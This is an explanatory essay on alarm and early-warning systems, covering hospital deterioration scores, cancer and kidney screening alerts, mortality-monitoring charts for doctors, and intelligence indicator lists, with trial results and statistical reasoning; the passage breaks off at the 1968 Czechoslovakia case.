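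A nurse who looks back over the chart may well see the trend, but NEWS2 doesn't specify a response to it, and some nurses are more confident than others in reading trends. In *Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward*, some nurses said they did not know what a normal trend should look like and found it hard to interpret an odd trend that stayed within the thresholds. Several wanted a clear protocol.

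### Patients whose normal values count as abnormal

The normal ranges come from the general population, and people with a chronic illness may normally fall outside them. The main example is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Someone with COPD who has an oxygen saturation of 90% and takes 22 breaths a minute on an ordinary day would score 5 on the table above, which is enough for an urgent assessment. Doctors might then give unnecessary treatment, including too much oxygen, which is dangerous for some of these patients. Staff might also learn to disregard the patient's high scores and miss a real decline.

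The 2017 revision added a second oxygen scale for patients at risk from too much oxygen, with a target of 88% to 92%. On this scale the same person scores 2, with both points for fast breathing. According to a study by Echevarria and colleagues, cited by Forster and colleagues, the second scale reduced alerts in patients with COPD without missing any bad outcome that the ordinary scale caught. It also raised a standard measure of accuracy, explained below, from 0.65 to 0.72. But it changes the scoring of only one of the six signs.

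Forster's team tested how well NEWS2 predicted death within 24 hours among respiratory patients in Nottingham. In 2015–2017, a trigger of 5 flagged 87% of the readings taken in the last day of life among all the patients, but only 77% among those with COPD. The researchers conclude that the score works less well in COPD. Their second group of patients, from 2017–2019, makes this less certain, because the score was almost as accurate in patients with COPD as in all the patients. The trigger still flagged a smaller share of the readings before a death in patients with COPD, but it also gave fewer false alerts. Raising the trigger would have the same effect, so patients with COPD may need a different threshold more than a different score.

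### What a trend adds to prediction

Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alerts against false ones at every possible trigger. It also has a simpler meaning. Pick one set of readings at random from those taken in the 24 hours before a death, and another from the rest. If S₁ is the score of the first and S₀ the score of the second, then

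AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. NEWS2 reached 0.888 in Nottingham in 2015–2017, so it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time.

The largest test of trends is *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016). It used records of 269,999 admissions to five Illinois hospitals. In about 6% of these, the patient died on the ward, had a cardiac arrest or moved to intensive care. The researchers averaged each vital sign over four-hour blocks and tested whether adding earlier values improved the prediction for the next block. A systematic review, *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019), reports the results.

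| | AUC, current value | AUC with the best addition | Best addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.70 | 0.73 | Highest earlier value |
| Heart rate | 0.63 | 0.66 | Slope of the previous six values |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.61 | 0.64 | Slope of the previous six values |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.59 | 0.63 | Lowest earlier value |
| Temperature | 0.57 | 0.58 | Slope, change or variability |

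Averaged over all the vital signs, the slope raised the AUC by 0.013, while the change since the last reading lowered it by 0.002. Noise again hides the change between consecutive readings, and a slope fitted to six readings is only about a sixth as noisy as the difference between two. A nurse who compares a reading with the previous one is therefore using the least informative measure of the trend.

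The gains are small partly because the current value already reflects much of the trend, since the latest readings are usually bad once a patient has been getting worse for a day. This overlap also weakens studies that show only that rising scores go with more deaths. In an Irish study of 1,165 patients that Brekke's team describes, 10% of those whose score rose by the day after admission died in hospital, compared with 1.1% of the others. But patients whose score has risen also tend to have a higher score, so the comparison can't separate the risk linked to a rise from the risk linked to a high score.

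Brekke and colleagues screened 7,366 studies and found only two that met their criteria. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for Churpek's study and very low for the other, which covered 44,531 admissions to a Canadian hospital. The Canadian study compared patients' first five days in hospital with their last five. Points for fast or slow breathing rose among patients who died and fell among survivors, but none of the study's differences was statistically significant. Clinicians also couldn't make this comparison during a patient's stay, because they wouldn't know which five days would be the last.

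Forster's team tried a simpler method that would work even on a paper chart. They added the highest NEWS2 score of the previous 24 hours to the latest one. This raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.902, so it ranked 14 more pairs correctly in every thousand. In the second group of patients, alerting at a combined score of 12 flagged as many of the readings before a death as alerting at a NEWS2 score of 5, with 9% fewer alerts.

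However, this combined score measures how ill a patient has recently been, not whether they are getting better or worse. A patient who has improved from 8 to 4 scores 12 and triggers an alert, while one who has risen to 5 for the first time that day scores at most 10 and does not. So although the combined score is more accurate overall, it may do worse for the patients for whom a trend alert would be most useful. Churpek's best addition for breathing rate, the highest earlier value, is a similar measure.

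### The cost of the alerts

In the first Nottingham group, a trigger of 5 produced 32 alerts for every one that came within 24 hours of a death. The other figures for that group imply that about 1% of all readings did so. Suppose nurses take 10,000 sets of readings, 103 of them in the last day of a patient's life:

| | Trigger of 5 | Trigger of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before a death that trigger an alert | 90 | 70 |
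| Readings before a death that do not | 13 | 33 |
| Other alerts | about 2,770 | about 990 |

Raising the trigger to 7 removes nearly two-thirds of the unnecessary alerts but more than doubles the number of missed readings before a death. Alerting when a single sign scores 3 points catches slightly more of these readings, with 38 alerts for each one. At a trigger of 5, patients with COPD have 39 alerts for each one that comes before a death, partly because fewer of them die.

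Not all the other alerts are false alarms in the ordinary sense. Some of these patients were seriously ill, and some may have lived because a doctor responded to the readings. The count also includes each set of readings separately, so a patient who stays at a score of 5 for a day, with the hourly checks that the protocol requires, can produce 24 alerts.

But answering these alerts takes a lot of time. If nurses on a 30-bed respiratory ward check each patient four times a day, the Nottingham rates would give about 34 alerts a day, which would take a clinician more than 11 hours at 20 minutes per assessment. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports concern that a trigger of 5 could send on-call doctors an unmanageable number of alerts, and notes that some hospitals let senior nurses cancel them, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place. This is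 sensible, and it reduces the habituation that frequent alarms cause. But it also makes the decision to call depend on the nurse's sense of normal again, and a score of 6 can come to seem normal in a patient who has had it for three days.

A more accurate score would produce fewer unnecessary alerts. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues of six studies that compared points-based scores with statistical models. Staff had to assess 7.1 patients for each true case of deterioration with the points-based scores, and 4.9 with the models. This suggests that a better score could cut the work by almost a third. These figures aren't comparable with the Nottingham ones, because deterioration is much more common than death within a day.

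An alarm can also depend directly on a rising score. A hospital in Taiwan set its computers to alert staff when a patient's NEWS reached 7 or exceeded the highest of the previous three scores. The invented patient above would have triggered the alert at 12:00 if the overnight scores were no higher than 1. Many stable patients would trigger it too, because when a score only fluctuates at random, the newest of four values is the highest up to a quarter of the time. The hospital's cardiac arrest rate fell from 2.53% before the change to 1.56% afterwards, but the hospital also trained staff and set up a monitoring team, and there was no comparison hospital.

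### Has NEWS reduced deaths?

In *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that either version of the score improves outcomes and found 20 studies, including the Taiwanese one. Combining the 11 studies with usable figures, they estimated that the odds of death were 21% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%). They rated the certainty of this result as low, and it may well overstate the benefit.

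Seventeen of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, with no control group. Many of them compared different seasons, such as January to June with July to December, so the effect of a milder season could be mistaken for a benefit of the score. Only the before-and-after studies showed fewer deaths. The one randomised trial, which covered 69,656 patients in Belgium, and the two studies that compared separate groups showed no difference. When Scott's team left out results that had appeared only in conference abstracts, the estimated reduction in deaths shrank to 9%, with a confidence interval from a 22% reduction to a 7% increase.

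The largest study, of 13 million hospital patients in the UK, estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.0001, or almost no effect. However, the comparison hospitals used other early-warning scores, so the result suggests that NEWS saved no more lives than those scores did. It is weak evidence on whether using any score is better than using none.

Scott and colleagues think that staff may not have followed the protocols for calling help, or that the protocols were unsuitable. Earlier research found that staff often fail to call, for reasons including fear, hierarchy and low confidence. Deaths also fell more in studies that combined the score with other measures, often including rules for calling a response team. This supports the explanation, although most of these studies were also uncontrolled. Scott's team supports continued use of the scores because no study reported harm. A randomised trial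 comparing the score with no score may no longer be possible in the NHS, where most hospitals already use it.

### Why did the MERIT trial find no benefit?

The Australian MERIT trial, which predates NEWS, tested the response to an alarm. Staff could summon a medical emergency team, a group trained in critical care, when a patient met set criteria such as an extreme heart rate. The trial randomised 23 hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual (*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, 2005). It randomised whole hospitals because staff who had learned the new calling criteria would have applied them to control patients too. After two months of baseline measurements and four months of training, the teams ran for six months.

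The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* reports rates of 5.31 per 1,000 patients with teams and 5.86 without (p = 0.804). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 fewer to 1.9 more events per 1,000 patients. Relative to the rate without teams, that ranges from a 42% reduction to a 33% increase, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit.

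The simplest explanation is that staff often did not call the team. In the hospitals with teams, staff had not called before 30% of the cardiac arrests in which the patient had met the criteria for more than 15 minutes, nor before half of the unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths in patients who met the criteria. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* compares MERIT with a single hospital where deaths after surgery did fall. That hospital had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients and 12 months of preparation, compared with 8.7 calls and four months in MERIT. But surgical patients may need more calls, and the hospital's comparison was not randomised.

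The control hospitals may also have improved. To prevent this, the researchers did not publicise the trial in those hospitals, and the managers there agreed to run their cardiac arrest teams as before, according to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*. Even so, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across the two groups combined. If Australian doctors were already becoming quicker to call for help, the medical emergency teams had less room to improve outcomes.

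The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. Unplanned intensive-care admissions made up most of the combined rate (4.68 of the 5.86 per 1,000 in the control hospitals). A team that recognises a dying patient early may well send that patient to intensive care, which MERIT counted as a failure. Deaths alone fell from 1.18 to 1.06 per 1,000, a difference far too small for a trial of this size to confirm.

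### A children's score and a team of remote nurses

The EPOCH trial tested the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System, a severity score for children, at 21 hospitals in seven countries. Ten hospitals used the score and 11 continued without one. The trial covered 144,539 discharges between 2011 and 2015. There were 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges at the hospitals using the score and 1.56 at the others. After adjustment for the hospitals' earlier death rates, the odds of death were almost identical (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.69).

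Few children die in hospital, so the trial included only about 250 deaths. MD Magazine's *Bedside Pediatric Early Warning System Does Not Reduce All-Cause Mortality* reports the view that this may have been too few to show a difference in mortality. The score did reduce a measure of late admission to intensive care by about 23%, after adjustment, so staff seem to have acted sooner. Either this did not affect survival, or the trial was too small to detect the effect.

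From 2016 to 2019, Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer that runs its own hospitals, introduced an automated score at 19 hospitals in northern California. The computer calculated each patient's risk from the electronic record. Nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients above the threshold and then contacted the hospital's rapid-response team. This dealt with two of the problems in MERIT, because busy ward nurses didn't have to decide whether to call and didn't receive every raw alert.

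The hospitals started using the system at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the threshold after it was running (15,487 hospital stays) with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it (28,462 stays). The risk of dying within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The comparison included only patients who reached the threshold, about 8% of all stays, so it focused on people the alarm could help.

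This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but the hospitals were not randomised. Patients treated with the system came later, on average, than the comparison patients, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference, even though the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The result also depends on paying for the remote nurses, so it doesn't show whether the same score would work on a ward where staff had to handle the alerts themselves.

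### An alarm that follows the nurses

The CONCERN trial, led by researchers at Columbia University and published in 2025, tested a system that uses machine learning on nurses' records. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much, and they respond by checking more often. The system uses information such as how often and when nurses assess a patient to produce a new risk score every hour. Of the systems in these trials, it comes closest to following a trend, although the trend is in the nurses' behaviour.

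The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system reduced the risk of death by over 35% and detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Patients also went home more than half a day sooner on average.

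Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. This is probably one of the ways the system saved lives, so a hospital needs spare intensive-care beds to get the same benefit. The increase also supports the objection to MERIT's main outcome. Staffing may matter more than usual, since the score relies on nurses having time to check on patients who worry them. On a very short-staffed ward, fewer checks could make a patient look safer.

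The effect is surprisingly large for a system that only displays a score, and it needs to be replicated in other hospitals. At the reported death rates, the trial had about 450 deaths if its two groups were similar in size. Doctors and nurses who moved between units may have carried new habits into the control units, but this is unlikely to explain the result because it would have made the difference smaller. A bigger uncertainty is whether the benefit came from the nurses' records in particular. Staff in the control units saw no CONCERN score, so the trial can't show whether an hourly score based on vital-sign trends would have done as well.

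Newer research on trends is still mostly prediction from past records. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, a 2026 study, used the records of adult patients at a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England, to build a model that updates its estimate of each patient's risk over time. To find out whether following the trend saves lives, researchers would have to randomise wards to use a score with or without its trend, and give both groups the same response team.

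## What have personal baselines and running totals of deaths achieved in medicine?

The largest test of an alarm based on each person's own trend was the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS), which took place outside hospital wards. Between 2001 and 2005, it randomised 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74. A quarter were offered a yearly blood test, a quarter a yearly ultrasound scan, and half no screening. Screening continued until the end of 2011.

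The blood test measured CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release. Doctors commonly treat a level above 35 units per millilitre as abnormal. But healthy women have different usual levels, so a rise from 10 to 25 can be more worrying than a steady 40. The trial therefore used the risk of ovarian cancer algorithm (ROCA), which compares a woman's whole series of readings with two patterns. Without cancer, the readings fluctuate around her own usual level. With cancer, they do so up to a change point and then rise. The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

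odds of cancer after the test = odds before the test × P(readings | cancer) / P(readings | no cancer)

Suppose a woman's odds of having cancer are 1 to 2,000 before the test, and her readings are 40 times as likely with cancer as without it. Her odds after the test are then 1 to 50.

From 2005, a woman whose risk was above 1 in 3,500 had another blood test three months later. If her risk was above 1 in 1,000, she had a blood test and a scan within six weeks, and if it was above 1 in 5, the protocol recommended surgery whatever the scan showed. The researchers had lowered the first two limits that year to keep sending about 15% of women for the three-month test and 2% for the six-week test and scan, so those limits depended on how many women the trial meant to recall rather than on a fixed level of risk.

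### More cancers found, but no clear fall in deaths

Menon, Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers*, examined 155 invasive cancers diagnosed during yearly screening or within a year of it. The algorithm flagged 87% of them, while a fixed limit of 35 would have flagged 41%. This comparison, which gave the paper its title, overstates the algorithm's advantage because the algorithm also recalled many more healthy women than a limit of 35 would have. A fixed limit of about 21 would have recalled the same share of healthy women as the algorithm and flagged 68% of the cancers.

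The remaining advantage of 19 percentage points may still be slightly too large. Women whom the algorithm flagged had further tests, which could find a hidden cancer. Women whom only the fixed limit would have flagged did not have these tests, so their cancers counted only if symptoms led to a diagnosis within a year.

The first results on deaths were encouraging. Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016), in *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, estimated that the blood test reduced deaths from ovarian cancer by 15%, though the 95% confidence interval ran from a 30% reduction to a 3% increase. The reduction seemed to be larger after the first seven years (23%, compared with 8% before). A delayed benefit was plausible because screening can't prevent deaths until women have had time to develop the disease and die of it.

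It did not last. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reported 296 deaths among 50,625 women in the blood-test group and 619 among 101,314 unscreened women, or 585 and 611 per 100,000 (p = 0.58). In the data from 2015 onwards, the death rate was 5% higher with the blood test, again well within the range of chance. Ultrasound screening did not significantly reduce deaths either.

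The blood test did find some cancers earlier. Stage I cancers are confined to the ovaries or fallopian tubes. Stage III cancers have spread within the abdomen, and stage IV cancers have spread beyond it.

| Stage at diagnosis | Cancers per 100,000 unscreened women | Cancers per 100,000 women in the blood-test group | Share who died, unscreened | Share who died, blood-test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
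| I | 209 | 306 | 9% | 15% |
| II | 72 | 83 | 33% | 38% |
| III | 503 | 478 | 77% | 79% |
| IV | 205 | 154 | 84% | 79% |

### How earlier detection can leave deaths unchanged

Earlier diagnosis can make survival look longer without delaying any deaths. If a woman will die at 70 whatever happens, finding her cancer at 66 instead of 68 doubles her survival after diagnosis from two years to four. UKCTOCS avoided this error by counting deaths among all the women in each group from randomisation.

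The number of stage III cancers, which caused most of the deaths, hardly changed. If the cancers in the blood-test group had been as deadly at each stage as those in the unscreened group, about 283 women in the blood-test group would have died, compared with about 309 in an unscreened group of the same size. So the shift in stages could have prevented at most about 8% of the deaths, too few for even this trial to detect reliably.

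Among women with stage I cancer, those in the blood-test group were also more likely to die (23 of 155, compared with 20 of 212). The numbers are small, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that some cancers were aggressive and would have been fatal no matter when doctors found them.

A later analysis of high-grade serous cancer, the type that causes most ovarian cancer deaths, suggests a small benefit. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer*, found that 75% of these cancers were advanced at diagnosis in the blood-test group, compared with 86% in the unscreened group. Surgeons also removed all visible cancer more often in the blood-test group. Eighteen years after randomisation, estimated survival was 21% with the blood test and 14% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference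 0.4 to 13 percentage points). That difference amounts to about 18 lives among the 259 women in the blood-test group who had this cancer. The analysis was exploratory, but a benefit of that size would be compatible with the trial's overall result.

*Can ovarian cancer screening work?* (Lange, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used the trial's records to model how long high-grade serous cancers can be detected before they spread. It estimated that this window lasts only 0.29 years on average, or about 15 weeks, and that in the model a perfect yearly test would catch only about 28% of these cancers in time. Confirming a suspicion also took time. Among the screen-detected cancers in the 2015 analysis, the median time from the yearly blood test to surgery was 20 weeks. It was 30 weeks for women whose CA125 was still in the normal range, the group in which the algorithm had the greatest advantage over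 the usual limit.

Lange and colleagues calculate that preventing about 20% of deaths would take a window of a year and a test that detects at least 70% of early cancers. Continuing the screening until 2020 would have reduced deaths by 15% at most. They call the short window the main explanation for the trial's result. However, their model assumes that a cancer found early is as survivable as any other early cancer, and the stage I deaths give some reason to doubt this. Shorter gaps between tests might help. *Evidence of Stage Shift in Women Diagnosed With Ovarian Cancer* describes a study that used the same algorithm every four months in women at high risk. Ten of the 19 cancers were at stage I or II, but the study had no control group, so it could not show whether this saved lives.

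The alarm also led to unnecessary surgery. For every ovarian or related cancer that the blood-test programme found, about two women had surgery that revealed no cancer. With ultrasound screening, the figure was about ten. About 3% of the women who had this surgery had complications. The researchers do not recommend either kind of screening for the general population.

### Alerts for failing kidneys

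Ovarian cancer is hard to find early because it may spread within months, but acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, usually shows up in routine blood tests. Doctors can respond the same day by stopping harmful drugs or correcting a lack of fluid. The tests measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Under the usual criteria, an electronic alert goes off if creatinine rises by 0.3 mg per decilitre within two days or to 1.5 times the patient's baseline within a week. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would trigger the alert, even though both values can be normal.

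England's version uses the lowest result from the past week as its baseline or, if there were no tests that week, the median of the past year's results. This suits sudden injury but not slow decline. If a patient's creatinine rises by 20% a year, the latest result will be only about 10% above the past year's median, so the alert will never go off.

Francis Perry Wilson and colleagues published the first randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury in 2015, with 1,201 patients in the alert group and 1,192 in the usual-care group. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, a doctor and a pharmacist received a page within an hour of each injury. The odds of death were 16% higher with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 19% lower to 68% higher. Treatment hardly changed, and an alert that doesn't change treatment has little chance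 of helping patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference in specialist consultations or in prescriptions of drugs that can harm the kidneys. On surgical wards, however, more patients in the alert group had dialysis.

The same review mentions a later analysis suggesting that alerts might help most when the injury develops slowly. That is plausible, because doctors are more likely to notice a fast decline without an alert. But the researchers looked for this group after a trial had shown no overall benefit, so the finding needs testing in a new trial.

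In 2021 Wilson's team reported a larger trial of about 6,000 patients in six US hospitals. Alerts again made no difference overall to the combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death. However, in the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% died with alerts and 8.6% without. This could be a chance result in a small subgroup, but the difference is too large to ignore. The cause is unknown, but doctors with less access to kidney specialists may have responded to a mild injury with treatment that did more harm than the injury.

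*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial with 2,208 patients, found that alerts changed treatment but not outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and fewer prescriptions of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, but also with more dialysis, and deaths did not fall.

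Alerts may work better when hospitals also agree on how to respond to them. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* describes one randomised trial in which staff recognised more kidney injuries, gave more of the recommended care and sent patients home sooner, but deaths within 30 days did not fall. NHS England required all its hospital laboratories to introduce the alerts in 2015, before most of this evidence existed.

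### When the rate of rise adds little

Doctors measure a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) to look for prostate cancer. One guideline recommended that men consider a biopsy if their PSA rose by more than 0.35 nanograms per millilitre a year, even if the level was low. But *Biomarkers for prostate cancer* reports that studies of men from the major randomised trials found no benefit from using this rate, known as PSA velocity, in screening. In one study of 4,907 men, velocity had a correlation of 0.93 with the PSA level, and adding it did not significantly improve predictions of cancer.

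The high correlation makes sense if PSA grows in proportion to its level. If it grows 20% a year, a man with a PSA of 2 gains 0.4, while a man with a PSA of 8 gains 1.6. The second man's velocity is four times as high, but most of that information is already in his level. Velocity also picks up noise. If a PSA of 2 fluctuates by 15% for harmless reasons, a reading can change by 0.3 without any growth.

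Measuring PSA growth differently may help. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Trends Predict the Probability of Prostate Cancer*, a study of US veterans, separated the PSA that healthy tissue produces from an exponentially growing part due to cancer. The growth rate of the cancer-related part helped to predict cancer, but mainly in men whose readings stayed close to a consistent trend. All the men had undergone a biopsy, so the result may not apply to ordinary screening. A January 2026 review, *Optimizing Prostate Biopsy Pathways*, still lists the simpler measure, PSA velocity, among those that guide biopsy decisions.

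A personal baseline was more useful for CA125, probably because women's usual levels differ but each woman's level stays fairly steady until a tumour grows.

### Running totals of patients' deaths

Hospitals can also use a cumulative alarm to monitor their doctors. A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them, so the alarm has to adjust for each patient's risk. One version of CUSUM tests whether the odds of death have doubled. For a patient with predicted risk p, a death adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the total and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). At a risk of 1%, a death adds 0.68 and a survival subtracts 0.01. At 30%, a death adds only 0.43 and a survival subtracts 0.26.

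In 2003 the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied charts of this kind to past data from two British scandals, one of which concerned children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The public inquiry estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died there after open-heart surgery than would have died at a typical unit. It also concluded that there had been enough data to raise questions from the late 1980s. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, raised concerns from 1990, but the operations continued until 1995. A chart would have made the problem harder to dispute, but the hospital also needed someone with the duty and authority to act on it.

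The other scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. A public inquiry found that he had murdered 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, most of them older women. Nobody was comparing his patients' death rate with the expected rate. A running total could have triggered an alert in the mid-1980s, more than ten years before his arrest, when most of his victims were still alive.

The researchers who drew that chart already knew whom to look for. A system that monitors every doctor will also flag innocent ones. If it covered 30,000 family doctors and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 each year, it would flag 30 innocent doctors a year, or 600 over 20 years, to find perhaps one murderer. Paul Aylin and colleagues tried such charts on about 1,000 family doctors in a pilot study, also published in 2003. In *The Art of Statistics* (2019), Spiegelhalter describes a doctor whom a pilot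 system flagged for a death rate even higher than Shipman's. The doctor worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes, and had helped many of his patients to die outside hospital, as they wished. An alarm like this can justify a discreet check of the records, but not an accusation.

Since 2007 Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust in England. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, by the group that runs the system, credits the system with a critical part in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. The study also found that death rates fell after alerts. But alerts follow unusually high numbers of deaths, and when those are partly due to chance, death rates will usually fall even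 if the hospital changes nothing. No hospitals had their alerts withheld at random for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the system.

A signal can also come from faulty records. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tested a chart on past data from a maternity unit and found a year with 27 babies in poor condition at birth, ten more than expected. It advises hospitals to check their data for errors before looking for any other cause.

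The best evidence that monitoring can save lives comes from a French randomised trial that Antoine Duclos and colleagues published in 2020. It covered 40 hospitals and about 155,000 patients who had digestive surgery. Surgical teams in half of the hospitals received regular Shewhart charts of their own patients' outcomes and met to discuss them. Their patients' odds of death fell by 16% relative to those in the other hospitals (95% confidence interval 1% to 29%). Shewhart charts test each period separately, so the result does not show that running totals would work as well. The meetings may also have mattered more than the alarms, because the teams discussed their results whether or not a chart had signalled.

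## Have indicator lists and long-term records improved intelligence warning?

A government that plans an attack usually tries to mislead foreign intelligence services. Since the late 1940s, analysts who watch for such attacks have used a method called indications and warning. An indicator is a step they would expect an adversary to take before acting, such as calling up reservists. An indication is evidence that the step is under way.

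Cynthia Grabo was a senior researcher from 1950 to 1975 for the Watch Committee, which brought several US agencies together every week to review signs of hostile action. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) sets out the method. It is a shortened version of the classified textbook she wrote for other analysts in the early 1970s.

### Lists written before a crisis

Analysts build an indicator list from three kinds of knowledge. The first is logic and history, which show what any country must do before a war, such as supplying its forces and moving or alerting them. The second is the adversary's military doctrine, which adds detail because staff officers tend to follow their training. The third is what the same country did in a recent crisis, ideally one that ended in fighting, since otherwise nobody can be sure which steps were real preparations. Analysts may break one heading, such as mobilisation,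 into a dozen specific items.

Like a threshold set in advance, an indicator list records what matters before analysts have become used to seeing it. Grabo thinks compiling the list may be the most useful part, because it makes people study how a particular country goes to war. She expects much less from the finished list, and writes that ticking off its items "has never produced warning, and it never will".

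The share of listed indicators that analysts observe can understate the risk of war, because a long list covers many kinds of war. Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the items, and intelligence services observe only some of those. If a list has 200 items, the adversary carries out 50 and analysts learn of 15, the score is 7.5%, which looks reassuring even on the eve of a war. A simple count also gives a minister's cancelled trip the same weight as a call-up of half a million reservists. Grabo gives more weight to expensive, disruptive steps, because governments rarely take them for show.

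Indicator lists also cannot show when an attack will come. Older lists sorted indicators into long-, medium- and short-term preparations, but most later ones dropped the distinction. The Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare before it crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956, while some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 had been ready for over three months.

The method's early record is hard to judge. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1972) claims that analysts using the method predicted both the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 and China's intervention later that year, and that almost nobody believed them. But she says the US indications groups were gravely concerned that spring that the Communist countries were preparing for aggression "in one or more areas", which is less specific than predicting an attack on South Korea. Policymakers probably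 never saw the groups' reports.

### Events in the order in which they happened

Grabo considers a chronology the analyst's most useful tool. The analyst briefly records every abnormal event, report or rumour that might point to an attack, notes how reliable each one is, and includes actions by the analyst's own side that may have provoked a reaction. Entries are ordered by the date an event happened, not the date the report arrived.

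| Report | Reached the analyst | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minister cancels a foreign trip | 5 May | 5 May |
| Tank division cancels leave | 9 May | 3 May |
| Fuel trains reach a border depot | 17 May | 5 May |
| Army requisitions civilian trucks | 29 May | 4 May |
| Field hospitals call up staff | 20 June | 4 May |

These five events all happened within three days, which suggests that somebody gave an order at the start of May. The pattern is hard to see when the reports are listed by arrival date, because they are spread over nearly seven weeks and each looks like an isolated oddity with an innocent explanation.

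A chronology can also mislead. Critics of the method told Grabo that it links events merely because they happened at the same time. She concedes that this is a fair objection when an analyst includes everything, but replies that after a crisis people nearly always judge more of the information relevant than they did at the time. That is weak support for the method, because people who know that a war began will see connections that may not have been there.

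Chronologies and extracts from original reports also provide an archived baseline. Grabo says that good warning files "improve with age", unlike files on current events. Hardly anyone asked for the studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt for ten years, but they were in demand in the summer of 1968, when most analysts' own files from 1956 no longer existed. Old files still need careful reading, because armies change. Grabo calls the study of China's intervention in Korea invaluable, but warns against treating it as an exact guide to how China would behave in future.

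Without such records, a report that things are normal means little. Grabo estimates that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who read nothing and reported "no change" every day would be right on about 19 days in 20 but wrong on the days when a warning was needed.

High standards of proof can also hide a build-up. Order-of-battle analysts, who keep the official record of where foreign units are, normally move a unit on the map only after they have identified it. In peacetime this avoids errors, although some changes take two or three years to appear. During a secret redeployment, thousands of unidentified troops may be moving while the map stays the same. According to Grabo, other analysts are then told they cannot report a growing threat because the map doesn't show one. She blames such rules for delaying warnings by weeks, citing the Chinese troop movements of 1950.

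Pieces of evidence can add up even when none is convincing alone. Under Bayes' rule, which the ovarian cancer test also used, a report that is 25% more likely to appear when an attack is coming than when one isn't multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.25. Five such reports, if independent, multiply the odds by 1.25⁵, or about three. But five reports that repeat one source count only once, and Grabo complains that much of what reaches analysts in a crisis is repetition.

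She describes a retrospective trial of this kind of calculation on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In mid-September the calculated odds were more than three to one against the Soviet Union placing strategic missiles in Cuba. By the end of the first week of October they had risen to even, a week before the United States found the missiles. The calculation would have supported a closer search but not a firm warning. The analysts assigned the probabilities after the crisis, knowing how it had ended, so figures calculated at the time might have risen more slowly.

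### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In the spring of 1968, Czechoslovakia's new leader, Alexander Dubček, began to loosen Communist controls. The Soviet Union moved some units to the Czechoslovak border on 7 and 8 May. More troops followed in late July, and by 1 August the deployment looked complete. Soviet-led forces invaded on the night of 20 August.

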